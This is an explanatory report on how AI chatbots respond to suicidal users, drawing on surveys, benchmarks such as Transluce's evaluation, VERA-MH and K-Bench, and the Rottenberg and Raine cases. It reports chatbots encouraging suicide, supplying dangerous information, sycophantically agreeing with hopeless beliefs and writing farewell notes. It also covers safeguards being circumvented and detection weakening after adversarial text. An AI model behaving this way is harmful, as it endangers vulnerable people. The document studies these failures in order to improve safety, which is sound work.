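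A chatbot can be honest about its limits without ending the conversation, so this advice need not contradict Pichowicz's "I cannot help you". It might say, "I'm an AI, and a crisis counsellor can do much more for you than I can. Could you call 988 now? You can keep writing to me while you wait." Kaveladze and colleagues themselves want chatbots to say that human support is more reliable, and to recommend emergency care when someone needs it, even if they object.

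*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the idea that providing a helpline number is not enough. It surveyed 53 American adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, most of whom were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 60% took a constructive step, such as trying a coping exercise, seeking professional care or talking to a friend or relative. But none reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person grew frustrated because "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep.

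The survey is small, and its 53 participants volunteered through a mental health charity's website and newsletter. Only four described active suicidal thoughts as the reason they turned to the chatbot, so a helpline may not have been the right step for many of the others. Over half had never tried a helpline in any crisis. Chatbots should still include a helpline number, because it adds little to a reply and the next person may be ready to call.

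It does suggest that a chatbot should find out why someone is reluctant. A person who fears a forced hospital stay needs a different answer from one who worries about wasting a volunteer's time. Zuromski and colleagues at the American service Crisis Text Line report that identifying and responding to such obstacles has shown promise outside chatbots, but whether a chatbot can do it remains untested.

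## Harmful answers and help with harmful tasks

The four kinds of harmful reply are encouragement of suicide, dangerous information, agreement with hopeless beliefs, and help with preparing for suicide, such as writing a farewell note. All four can result from tendencies that make a chatbot useful to other users.

### Four kinds of harm

The most obvious kind of harmful answer encourages suicide. *SimAI* (2026) reports a chatbot test that, for safety, used simulated users, which are language models that play people in distress. In one conversation, the chatbot told the user to go ahead and presented self-destruction as a form of transcendence. Developers are unlikely to have taught this deliberately. Someone who writes "I've finally made up my mind" usually means a decision such as leaving a job or entering a marathon, and people who rate replies will tend to prefer encouraging ones. A model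 trained on such ratings may therefore encourage any decision that it does not recognise as dangerous.

A chatbot can give dangerous information without encouraging suicide. Pretraining text contains facts that could help someone end their life, and post-training rewards complete, accurate answers, so a model may answer such questions, as ChatGPT did with most of the high-risk questions in McBain and colleagues' first test. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself and runs the nonprofit Now Matters Now. She said that reducing access to a person's preferred means is among the most effective ways to prevent suicide, and a chatbot that supplies this kind of information works directly against it. Developers have one advantage, because the content of the answer is often dangerous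 whoever asks. Even so, deliberate attempts to get past a chatbot's safeguards often succeed.

Agreement with hopeless beliefs is harder to spot because it can sound like good listening. Suppose someone writes, "I've had every chance a person could have and I wrecked them all. It isn't going to change." If the chatbot praises their honesty and self-knowledge, it also accepts their belief that nothing will change. Whiteside describes an acute crisis as tunnel vision, in which the person can see only one way to stop the pain and does not realise that the feeling will probably weaken within days or even hours. They need someone to question their conclusion, which an agreeable chatbot does not do.

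Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them "sycophancy." The ratings used in post-training are one possible cause, but some psychologists also blame the business model. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association argues that chatbots flatter users because companies want to keep them engaged for as long as possible. Whiteside holds a similar view. Both are judging from outside the companies, and neither offers evidence about how any company trained its models. Ratings could produce the same flattery even if no one intended it.

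The amount of flattery varies widely between models. *DelusionEval* (2026) measured it in connection with delusions, where agreement can also do serious harm. The table shows how often three kinds of flattering behaviour occurred in two pairs of older and newer models.

| Model | Affirms the user | Tells the user their ideas have grand significance | Dismisses evidence against the user's belief |
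|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (older) | 88.6% | 45.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (newer) | 61.7% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (older) | 86.5% | 54.5% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (newer) | 82.8% | 33.3% | 4.4% |

The newer models still affirm people most of the time, which is often harmless, but they are much less likely to dismiss contrary evidence. Developers can evidently reduce the worst forms of agreement without making a chatbot cold. Hopelessness is not a delusion, though, and the rates may differ for suicidal users. Some of the direct evidence on these users is very weak. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1026*, for example, one user alleges that versions of Claude, GPT and DeepSeek treated suicide as a viable option when they vented about suicidal thoughts.

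### Why a chatbot writes the letter

Chatbots help with harmful tasks mainly because they take requests literally. A farewell letter, for example, may contain nothing dangerous. A hospice patient could write the same letter to their children, and a good chatbot would help. The letter becomes part of a suicide only because of the writer's situation, which the request may not mention.

A made-up example shows how training can favour writing the letter even if raters care a great deal about safety. Suppose raters score replies to 10,000 requests for help with a personal letter, and five of the requests come from people planning suicide. A harmless letter scores 1 point. A reply that first asks how the person is scores 0.8, because most users find the question unnecessary. A letter written for someone planning suicide scores −100. A model that always writes the letter then scores 9,995 − 500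 = 9,495 points, while a model that always asks first scores 8,000.

A model that uses the rest of the conversation can score higher than both. If it asks four of the five suicidal people how they are, and unnecessarily asks 100 of the others, it scores about 9,878 points. But training can produce such a model only if the rated examples include conversations in which something the person said earlier changes the right answer.

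### What Transluce found

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, tested for all these kinds of harm and published the results on 31 August 2026 in *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation*. The test covered 77 variants of models that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce generated more than 50,000 conversations, of about 20 messages each, between these models and 157 simulated users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. If Transluce spread them evenly, each variant had about four conversations with each user.

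Testing old and new models with the same simulated users allowed a fair comparison, which real conversations cannot provide. To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic looked for patterns in how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, and sent Transluce anonymised findings instead of the conversations.

Other language models then judged each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis. The other half are more exploratory, because clinicians have less basis for saying whether they do harm.

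The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they were much more likely than older ones to help the user connect with other people. They reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Those percentages do not measure replies about suicide, but they are consistent with the fall in sycophancy that *DelusionEval* found.

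Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested that users were writing about themselves. Some also helped with preparations for death, including farewell notes to loved ones. Axios' *Study*, a news report on the evaluation, suggests that most models help too readily with both, but Transluce's own account describes help with preparations for death as "few remaining instances". Transluce counted the cases, so its account is more reliable. Current models therefore seem to help with such creative writing generally, but with farewell notes only occasionally.

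Neither result measures how often chatbots fail in real use. Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, so a failure that is common in its conversations may be rare among chatbot users overall. The comparison with older models is also limited, because companies had withdrawn those models from their consumer apps. Transluce could test them only through developer APIs, without any safeguards the apps had included.

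Transluce directly compared the apps and APIs of current models and found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. This seems to contradict Cantor and colleagues, whose five models answered high-risk questions much less often in the apps, but the tests measured different things. Cantor and colleagues asked single, blunt questions about suicide, which an extra safeguard in an app can detect from their wording. Such a safeguard would be much less effective against a short story that gradually turns into the user's own story.

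### When help and harm share a reply

According to Axios, Transluce also found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply. A chatbot may urge someone to seek support and then supply the story or practical help they asked for. Such replies are still harmful, but they are better than the older pattern, in which harmful replies often expressed no concern.

Including a hotline number does not make the rest of a harmful reply safe, because the person can use the harmful part and ignore the number. Someone who asked for a farewell note now has it whether or not they call, and Ajmani and colleagues' survey suggests that many will not. The number may even make matters worse, because it makes the reply look responsible and so users and raters pay little attention to what follows.

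Some of these mixed replies probably come from the way companies build their products. A separate risk detector can display a crisis banner while the language model, which may have no information about the banner, continues with the task. Both parts are then behaving as they were trained to. The model can also produce a mixed reply on its own if it has learned to add a crisis line whenever suicide comes up but not to reconsider the request.

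Harmful replies are also hard to score. On a checklist like DistressBench's, a reply that writes a farewell note but does everything else right can still earn most of the points. Transluce avoids this problem by measuring each behaviour separately, so the helpful parts of a reply don't offset the harmful ones.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she died by suicide in February 2025. She had left a job in public health policy the year before, travelled, and then moved in with her parents as her sleep, anxiety and mood got worse. They helped her find a therapist and doctors. Neither her parents, her therapist nor her best friend knew she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend looked through Sophie's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later shared them with NPR.

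In much of the log, Rottenberg used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, such as looking up recipes, editing cover letters and thinking of names for a puppy. She also gave it a prompt that other people had shared online, which told it to act as a therapist called Harry, and it introduced itself as her personal therapist. It advised her on morning routines, medication and supplements when she asked.

When Reiley's daughter told ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts and that they were getting in the way of her recovery, it called her brave for saying so and gave her a six-step plan. The plan advised her to talk to a therapist, consider medication, write down what made the thoughts stronger and what helped, list people she trusted, and call 988. It is unclear whether she ever did. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore because so much of it came as bullet points.

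By the standards of the tests described so far, that was a fairly good reply. It recognised the risk, was compassionate, gave the right number and outlined a safety plan. But according to Reiley, ChatGPT never assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide or challenged her daughter's harshest thoughts about herself. Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought ChatGPT responded to each request but missed the state of mind behind it. She thought it should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist and helped her find a way to do so.

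According to NPR, ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for Reiley's daughter but later wrote the one she left for her parents. Reiley's 2025 essay, which Frances quotes, describes her daughter asking the chatbot to improve a note. The difference matters a little, because improving a draft is easier to treat as routine editing than writing a note from nothing. On either account, the refusals did not address the danger she was in. A counsellor who heard such a request would have treated it as an emergency and stayed with her. ChatGPT could not stay with her in that sense or bring in someone who could.

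The case shows that a widely used chatbot could give someone sound advice and later help the same person with a suicide note. It also shows how much a person can tell a chatbot without telling anyone else. It can't show how often this happens, because reporters cover deaths but rarely cover someone who calls a friend because a chatbot suggested it.

It also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter's death, but does believe that without it, more of the distress would have reached the people around her daughter, who might then be alive. Reiley may be right, but it is also possible that Rottenberg, who her mother says felt deeply ashamed of struggling, would have told no one. Reiley and her husband chose not to sue, but other families have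 sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots led their relatives to suicide or supported them in it after prolonged use.

The conversations also took place between the autumn of 2024 and early 2025. Mental health experts told Chatterjee that general-purpose chatbots have become much safer since then, and Transluce's results support this. OpenAI says it has kept strengthening ChatGPT's responses with advice from such experts. But Transluce still found a few failures among recent models, including help with farewell notes, so a newer chatbot might make the same mistake.

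### Fiction, letters and the cost of refusing

Training chatbots to refuse any writing about suicide would be a mistake, even though it could prevent much of this. Novelists, songwriters and playwrights write about suicide, and so do bereaved relatives and people who have survived an attempt. A blanket refusal would treat them all as dangerous, including those for whom writing may be a way to cope.

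Judd and colleagues' concern about chatbots that withdraw plausibly applies to fiction too. A person who cannot yet say "I want to die" may be able to express that thought through a character, and refusing to write the story would then end the only conversation about it that they were willing to have.

A story about suicide can be fiction or a disclosure of the user's own risk, and it can be hard to tell which. While Transluce was doing its research, a friend of its chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, shared some suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them. According to Axios, it included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. A detail like a real friend's reaction should make a chatbot stop and ask whether the story is about the user, since a novelist could answer in a few seconds.

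There is very little reason for a chatbot to help write a farewell note once a person has disclosed suicidal thoughts. It can decline and keep talking, perhaps by asking what they most want their family to know and whether they could tell one of them tonight. But a chatbot should not assume that everyone who asks for help with a last letter is suicidal, because people also write them for good reasons, such as a terminal illness.

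## How responses change over long conversations

Sophie Rottenberg wrote to ChatGPT for months, but most tests of chatbots use one message or a handful. A chatbot that handles a single message well may still fail someone who talks to it all evening, either because its replies get worse as the conversation grows or because they stay equally good but each one adds another chance for a mistake. If every reply has the same 2% chance of going wrong, a conversation of 40 exchanges has a 55% chance of containing at least one bad reply.

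### Why a conversation is harder than a message

Warning signs are often spread across several messages. Over an evening, a user might mention that they have stopped sleeping, then that they gave their record player to a nephew, and then ask how to close a bank account. If one in 2,000 users is suicidal, and each of these signs is six times as common among suicidal people as among others, the first sign raises the probability that this user is suicidal to 0.3%, the second to 1.8% and the third to nearly 10%. A detector that scores each message separately would never estimate more than 0.3%. The true probability would be lower than 10%, because these signs also occur together in people who are not suicidal, such as someone emigrating after a divorce, but it would still be far above 0.3%.

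The chatbot's own replies also become part of the text it continues. If it has spent thirty messages agreeing with someone or playing a character, it is likely to keep doing so. A reply that suddenly questioned the person's conclusions would not fit the earlier messages.

A language model can use only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the product has to drop or shorten the oldest part, which may be where the person said they wanted to die. Current windows can hold a long book, so this probably explains few failures within one conversation. The earlier text is more often lost when the person starts a new chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how one conversation may contain subtle signs of harmful intent, and the next may contain a request that looks harmless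 without those signs.

Safety training may also include too few long conversations. This is partly a guess, because companies do not publish their training examples, but long conversations take much more time to write and rate, and the public datasets on suicide consist mostly of isolated posts. A model trained on similar material would get plenty of practice responding when someone first discloses suicidal thoughts, but very little continuing the conversation an hour later.

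*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article, argues that people can deteriorate through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from others even when no reply is overtly unsafe. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* adds that a filter can misjudge whether a conversation is getting better or worse. It may flag every message from someone who describes their self-harm but gradually begins to name alternatives, even though that person is improving. It may also miss the danger when small talk drifts towards harmful detail, because each reply can pass on its own.

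### The same facts, one at a time

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, tested how much gradual disclosure matters. They wrote 12 scripts of five messages each. Eight went from vague distress to acute danger, and the other four described severe distress without suicidal thoughts. In July and August 2026 they sent the scripts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, ByteDance's Chinese chatbot, in three ways: each message alone in a new chat; all the messages so far together in a new chat, with an instruction to consider everything; and the messages one by one in an ordinary conversation.

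Experts decided in advance the latest point at which the chatbot should urge the person to get suitable help. Each row of the table covers 24 attempts, with the eight dangerous scripts run on all three chatbots.

| How the chatbot received the messages | Suitable help by the third message | Suitable help in time |
|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 1 | 10 |
| All together, with the instruction | 11 | 21 |
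| Ordinary conversation | 1 | 12 |

In an ordinary conversation, the chatbots had every earlier disclosure, yet they did barely better than when they had only the latest message. Five short messages are far too little text to fill a context window, so none could have dropped out of it. The instruction to consider everything may explain much of the difference, but Liu and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the layout or the chatbot's own earlier replies.

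The chatbots also differed widely around this average. Each was tested on eight scripts. In ordinary conversation, Doubao gave timely help in seven fewer scripts than in the combined format, and Gemini in three fewer, but ChatGPT did so in one more. With so few scripts, Gemini's result could be chance. ChatGPT's result suggests that a chatbot can handle gradual disclosure about as well as a summary, at least over five messages.

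These results suggest that some of the better scores from single-message tests overstate how well chatbots would do in longer conversations. The 15 chatbots that correctly judged 94% of psychiatric emergencies received every relevant fact in one long message. Weilnhammer and colleagues, who ran that study, say the next step is to test chatbots that must draw the facts out through conversation. Chatbots will probably do worse under those conditions, since they seldom ask about suicide unprompted.

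### Detection deep in a transcript

Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of much longer conversations, reported in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They preregistered the study, putting their plan on record beforehand, which left them less freedom to pick out flattering results. They took 400 statements that clinicians had checked, some containing suicidal ideation and some not, and inserted them into five psychotherapy transcripts and three artificial ones. A statement could come at the start or after as many as 200 speaker turns (about 100 exchanges). Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then judged whether it contained suicidal ideation.

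The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × correct share ÷ (sensitivity + correct share)

Clinicians scored 0.86 on average, which is what a person would score by catching 90% of the suicidal statements and being right in 82% of the alarms they raise. The clinicians' average was the same at 200 turns as at the start. In every model family, the models' scores fell as the conversation got longer. Larger and newer models did better but still declined.

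However, eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns. A model can therefore decline and still perform well, and a strong model late in a conversation may be more reliable than a weak one at the first message.

The drop in scores depended on the content of the conversation as well as its length. Kalinich and colleagues tested 12 of the best models over as many as 1,500 turns, with different kinds of preceding conversation. Scores fell furthest after adversarial text, which is written to push a model into misbehaving. Repeating the original instructions late in the conversation raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in the therapy transcripts, recovering 89% of the loss. After the adversarial text, it raised F1 by 0.08 and recovered only 38%.

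Dividing each gain by the share recovered gives an original loss of about 0.13 in therapy transcripts and 0.21 after adversarial text. These estimates are rough because they are calculated from medians. If 90% of a model's alarms were correct throughout, a fall in F1 from 0.90 to 0.77 would mean it caught about 67% of the suicidal statements instead of 90%.

A reminder could not have supplied knowledge that the models lacked, so they could still recognise suicidal ideation in the therapy transcripts but had become less likely to apply the instruction after so much other text. Liu and colleagues' result supports this explanation, since their most successful format also included an explicit instruction. In real use, a chatbot has no instruction to look for suicidal statements unless its developer has given it one.

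The test also leaves out much of what makes a real conversation difficult, because the models only had to classify a statement that followed a transcript of a conversation they hadn't taken part in. Although the study can show that detection weakens deeper into a conversation, it can't show whether an hour of agreeing with a user makes a chatbot more likely to keep agreeing.

### How risk moved from turn to turn

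SIM-VAIL, a study that used simulated users and was published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, comes closer to answering that question. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 user profiles, made by pairing five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking agreement or permission to do something risky. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Another language model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including failing to challenge suicidal thinking, encouraging dependence and playing down symptoms.

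Concerning chatbot behaviour tended to increase as conversations went on. It rose most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis, and more gradually with those who had depression. An average would describe few individual conversations well, because they fell into four patterns: some stayed at low risk, some got steadily worse, some became concerning soon after the first turn and stayed that way, and some got worse and then recovered.

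Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute the rise to what they call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. A depressed person says that nothing will improve, and the chatbot replies that it makes sense to withdraw. The person feels understood, withdraws further and sends a bleaker message, and the chatbot again replies with understanding. Someone grading any one of these replies alone might judge it kind.

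An experiment in the published version supports this account. The researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, and the exchanges that followed were safer, according to the University of Oxford. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports that the benefit persisted over five more turns. This is better evidence than the upward trend because the researchers changed one reply and observed what followed. Some of the benefit may have come through the simulated user, who had a better reply to respond to, but the early reply still affected the later exchanges.

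The upward trend may also have arisen because the simulated users, who were meant to pressure the chatbots, pushed harder as the conversations went on. A chatbot that was just as careful at turn nine as at turn one could then still score worse. Oxford warns that because of this pressure, the results do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Suicidality itself was not one of the five vulnerabilities. Depression was the closest, although the chatbots' replies did more to enable self-harm when the profiles were of depressed users who romanticised their suffering.

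Newer models were generally safer, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk scores and Grok 4 the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played most of the simulated users, which might have given it some advantage when it was tested.

### Lower scores that may not mean decline

On DistressBench, the 25 models averaged 74.2% when the user sent one message and 68.5% when the user sent several, but Rein and colleagues do not attribute the gap to responses getting worse as a conversation goes on. The longer conversations may have involved harder situations, and their checklists may have been harder to satisfy. A fair comparison would need the same situation and checklist at both lengths.

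They tried to measure decline directly by having clinicians label the replies turn by turn, but withdrew the result. The clinicians' agreement on those labels had a kappa of only about 0.03, compared with 0.64 on the last replies of the same conversations. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), other clinicians had a similar but milder difficulty, placing the start of risk at the same turn in only 61.3% of conversations. If experts cannot agree on when a conversation became dangerous, it is hard to say how late a chatbot detected the danger.

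That study also tested a separate safety system that monitors a mental health chatbot's conversations, and found no significant difference in its performance between conversations of up to ten turns and those of 11 to 18. There could still be a difference that the test did not detect, and 18 turns is still short, but decline may not be inevitable in a system built to follow a whole conversation.

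DistressBench also has an annex of 20 much longer transcripts, of about 40 exchanges each, and 18 of them contain at least one violation. Sycophancy was the most common, in 15 transcripts, followed by emotional dependency and reinforcement of psychosis, in ten each. However, all 20 conversations were with one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the users were trained testers trying to make it fail.

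The annex does not show that replies get worse as a conversation goes on either. A constant 5.6% chance of a violation in each reply would produce at least one violation in 90% of conversations of that length. The labels apply to whole transcripts, so nobody can tell from them whether the violations came mostly near the end. The distinction may matter little to a user in crisis, since one harmful reply can do damage at any point. It matters more to a developer, because reminders late in a conversation would help little if the replies were equally unreliable from the start.

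### OpenAI's statement and the Raine case

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. This is important evidence because OpenAI can examine far more long conversations than any outside researcher, but the company did not say how often the safeguards fail or at what length the failures begin.

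After an update in October 2025, OpenAI said its model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026 the company said further changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. A rate of 95% cannot rise by half, so the second test must have been harder or used a different measure. Without a starting figure, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

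OpenAI published its August statement on the day that Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025. Their lawsuit brought the problem of long conversations to wide public attention. The Raines allege that over months of use ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, a news report, cites the suit's count that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That number is hard to interpret by itself because ChatGPT also mentions suicide when it urges someone to call a suicide hotline.

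OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Even if ChatGPT did refer him to help that often, it could also have given the harmful replies that the family alleges. OpenAI's own example describes a conversation that contains both kinds of reply.

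Similar suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of a dozen earlier California suits brought by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners have been combined into a single coordinated proceeding. The group expects four more suits, filed on 14 October 2026, to join them. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on the same day, with allegations that include promoting suicide or failing to discourage it. The families were still waiting on 1 December 2026 to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

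## How chatbots are tested and how far the results can be trusted

Companies release new models every few months, and clinicians cannot read thousands of conversations with each one. Most recent tests therefore use other language models for much of the work. Some simulate users, and others, called LLM judges, grade the chatbot's replies against a written scoring guide, or rubric. DistressBench, SIM-VAIL and Transluce's evaluation all use simulated users, LLM judges or both, so their results depend on how well a language model can imitate a user or grade a reply.

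### An automated test, step by step

Clinicians and AI developers worked together to design VERA-MH, a chatbot safety test that covers only suicide risk. It has five requirements and four steps. Its makers have published all of its code, so readers can see how the testing works.

First, clinicians define the personas and the rubric. Belli and colleagues created 100 personas, with 30% each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10% at no risk. They randomly assigned the other traits, including age, money worries, social isolation and how readily the persona discloses suicidal thoughts. Language models then drafted biographical details and opening phrases, which clinicians checked. The personas have no assigned race, because a language model told to play a member of a group may play a stereotype.

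Next, a language model plays each persona in two conversations of up to 30 turns. Early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time, described their moods between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The model now has instructions to match the persona's way of speaking and to leave if the conversation stops being useful. Many conversations end with the simulated user leaving, apparently out of frustration.

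The LLM judge then reads each conversation and answers up to 35 short questions, most of them yes or no. The questions about each requirement start with the most serious failures. A serious failure, such as giving no crisis resource when guiding the person to human care, is rated "high potential for harm". A lesser one, such as giving an overwhelming list of resources, is rated "suboptimal". The judge moves on to the next requirement as soon as it finds a failure, so only a conversation that passes every question is rated "best practice". In an earlier version, the judge received the whole rubric at once and returned only its ratings, so nobody could tell why it had chosen them.

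Finally, a program adds up the ratings and produces a table showing how often the chatbot earned each rating on each requirement. With 100 personas, two conversations each, two judges and five requirements, a full run produces about 2,000 ratings. It costs about $220, which is cheap enough to repeat for every new model.

These shares exclude conversations that the judge marks "not relevant" because the user showed no sign of risk. That makes sense for the harmless personas, but it may also exclude conversations in which a high-risk persona reveals nothing and the chatbot never asks, even though a good counsellor might have discovered the danger. The results show how many conversations were excluded, and a figure well above 10% would be a warning.

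### How well the judge agrees with clinicians

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the LLM judge with human clinicians, using an earlier version of VERA-MH with ten personas. Three language models played the personas in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six clinicians shared the grading, three to each conversation, without knowing which chatbot they were reading.

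The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 on a measure much like kappa, and the judge's agreement with their majority rating was 0.81. A majority is easier to agree with than an individual, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a clinician. Suppose three clinicians each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their majority will be right 97% of the time, so a fourth clinician who is no better than the others will agree with it 88% of the time.

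It is fairer to treat the judge as one more rater in the group. Agreement was then 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone, so the judge was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with each other. This is still a good result for a program that can grade hundreds of conversations cheaply.

Bentley and colleagues tried four language models as judges. The models caught 77% to 85% of the cases that a majority of clinicians rated potentially harmful, but they also raised false alarms. GPT-4o's misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, so it rated 22% of the chatbots' behaviour as potentially harmful, compared with 24% for the clinicians. A judge like this can give a fairly accurate overall rate while being wrong about many individual conversations, so it is better suited to comparing chatbots than to deciding whether a particular person received a safe reply.

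The clinicians sometimes disagreed sharply too. When two of them gave different ratings, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. This is partly because of the scoring rule, under which one different answer can move a rating from the top of the scale to the bottom.

According to the GPT-4o judge, in half of the 90 conversations the chatbot failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. This was the most common serious failure, and reviews of earlier tests had also found it. The chatbot shared information about possible methods in only two conversations.

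### How realistic the simulated users are

The simulated users were less convincing than the judge. Clinicians rated their realism from 1 (not at all) to 5. The average was 3.4 for how they came across as people with mental health problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. The clinicians complained mainly about repetition. In one conversation, the model playing the user refused the role.

These ratings are hard to interpret because there is no agreed standard of realism. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. A simulated user might therefore seem unrealistic to a therapist but still resemble a real chatbot user.

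A more serious problem is that the simulated users often did not disclose the intended amount. The designers gave each persona a low, moderate or high level of disclosure, but clinicians' ratings matched that level only 36.5% of the time, barely better than the one third expected from guessing. Their ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and in nearly all the other cases the clinicians rated the risk lower than intended.

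A chatbot's score with "low disclosure" personas is therefore weak evidence of how it treats people who only hint at suicidal thoughts, the group that chatbots most often fail. The developers have since increased the number of personas tenfold and given the simulated users a memory of what they have said, which seems to reduce repetition. But the published comparison with clinicians applies to the old version.

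### Why a chatbot can score 95% on one test and 41% on another

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) used similar methods to compare far more models. Its September 2026 results cover 125 configurations of 33 models, where a configuration is a model with particular instructions and a particular reasoning setting. Each configuration talked to the same 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. Of these patients, 160 were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or several of these.

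To check the LLM judge, six clinicians rated 151 transcripts, with at least three ratings per transcript. The judge exactly matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of the items compared, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. As with VERA-MH, some of that difference comes from comparing the judge with a consensus rather than with individual clinicians. The 94.2% figure is also not corrected for chance agreement, and it seems to cover transcripts that the team used to refine the judge's instructions.

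The judge did best on the easiest items. It matched the consensus every time on clinical judgement, where clinicians agreed with each other 98% of the time. It matched only 87% of the time on risk exploration, which covers questions about topics including immediate danger, past attempts and sources of support. On the severity of a patient's suicide risk, which the 94.2% figure doesn't include, the judge matched the consensus 77.5% of the time, while pairs of clinicians agreed 65.7% of the time.

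Many of the K-Bench scores look almost perfect. The best overall score was 99.0 out of 100, for GPT-5.5. The "combined risk" score, which is based on clinical judgement and risk exploration, ranged from 52.4 to 96.1. Seven configurations scored above 95 on it, all of them versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

DistressBench gives a much less flattering picture, with a median score of 71.4%. Llama 4 Maverick came last there, with 41.2%, but scored 95.0 overall on K-Bench with its default instructions. The conversations differ, and K-Bench gives a chatbot up to 20 turns to cover everything while DistressBench grades only the last reply. But much of the gap probably comes from how K-Bench turns answers into scores:

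- A step that the chatbot takes only partly earns half a point.
- Steps that the conversation never reached do not count. If the 20 turns run out before any safety planning, the chatbot loses nothing for the missing plan.
- The combined risk score gives credit for clinical judgement, on which configurations averaged 99.8, as well as for risk exploration, on which they averaged 79.9. It seems to be close to a plain average of the two, so a chatbot with full marks for judgement would need only about 90 for exploration to reach 95.

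Suppose a chatbot recognises the danger and should then take ten further steps. It completes six and partly completes two, but the conversation ends before the last two. The table shows how much its score depends on the scoring rules.

| How the test scores the conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| Half credit for partial steps, unreached steps left out, result averaged with full marks for recognition | 94% |
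| The same, without recognition | 88% |
| Half credit for partial steps, unreached steps counted as missed | 70% |
| Credit only for complete steps | 60% |
| A pass only if every step is complete | Fail |

VERA-MH is closer to the bottom of this table because one serious omission gives the chatbot the lowest rating on that requirement, however good the rest of the conversation was.

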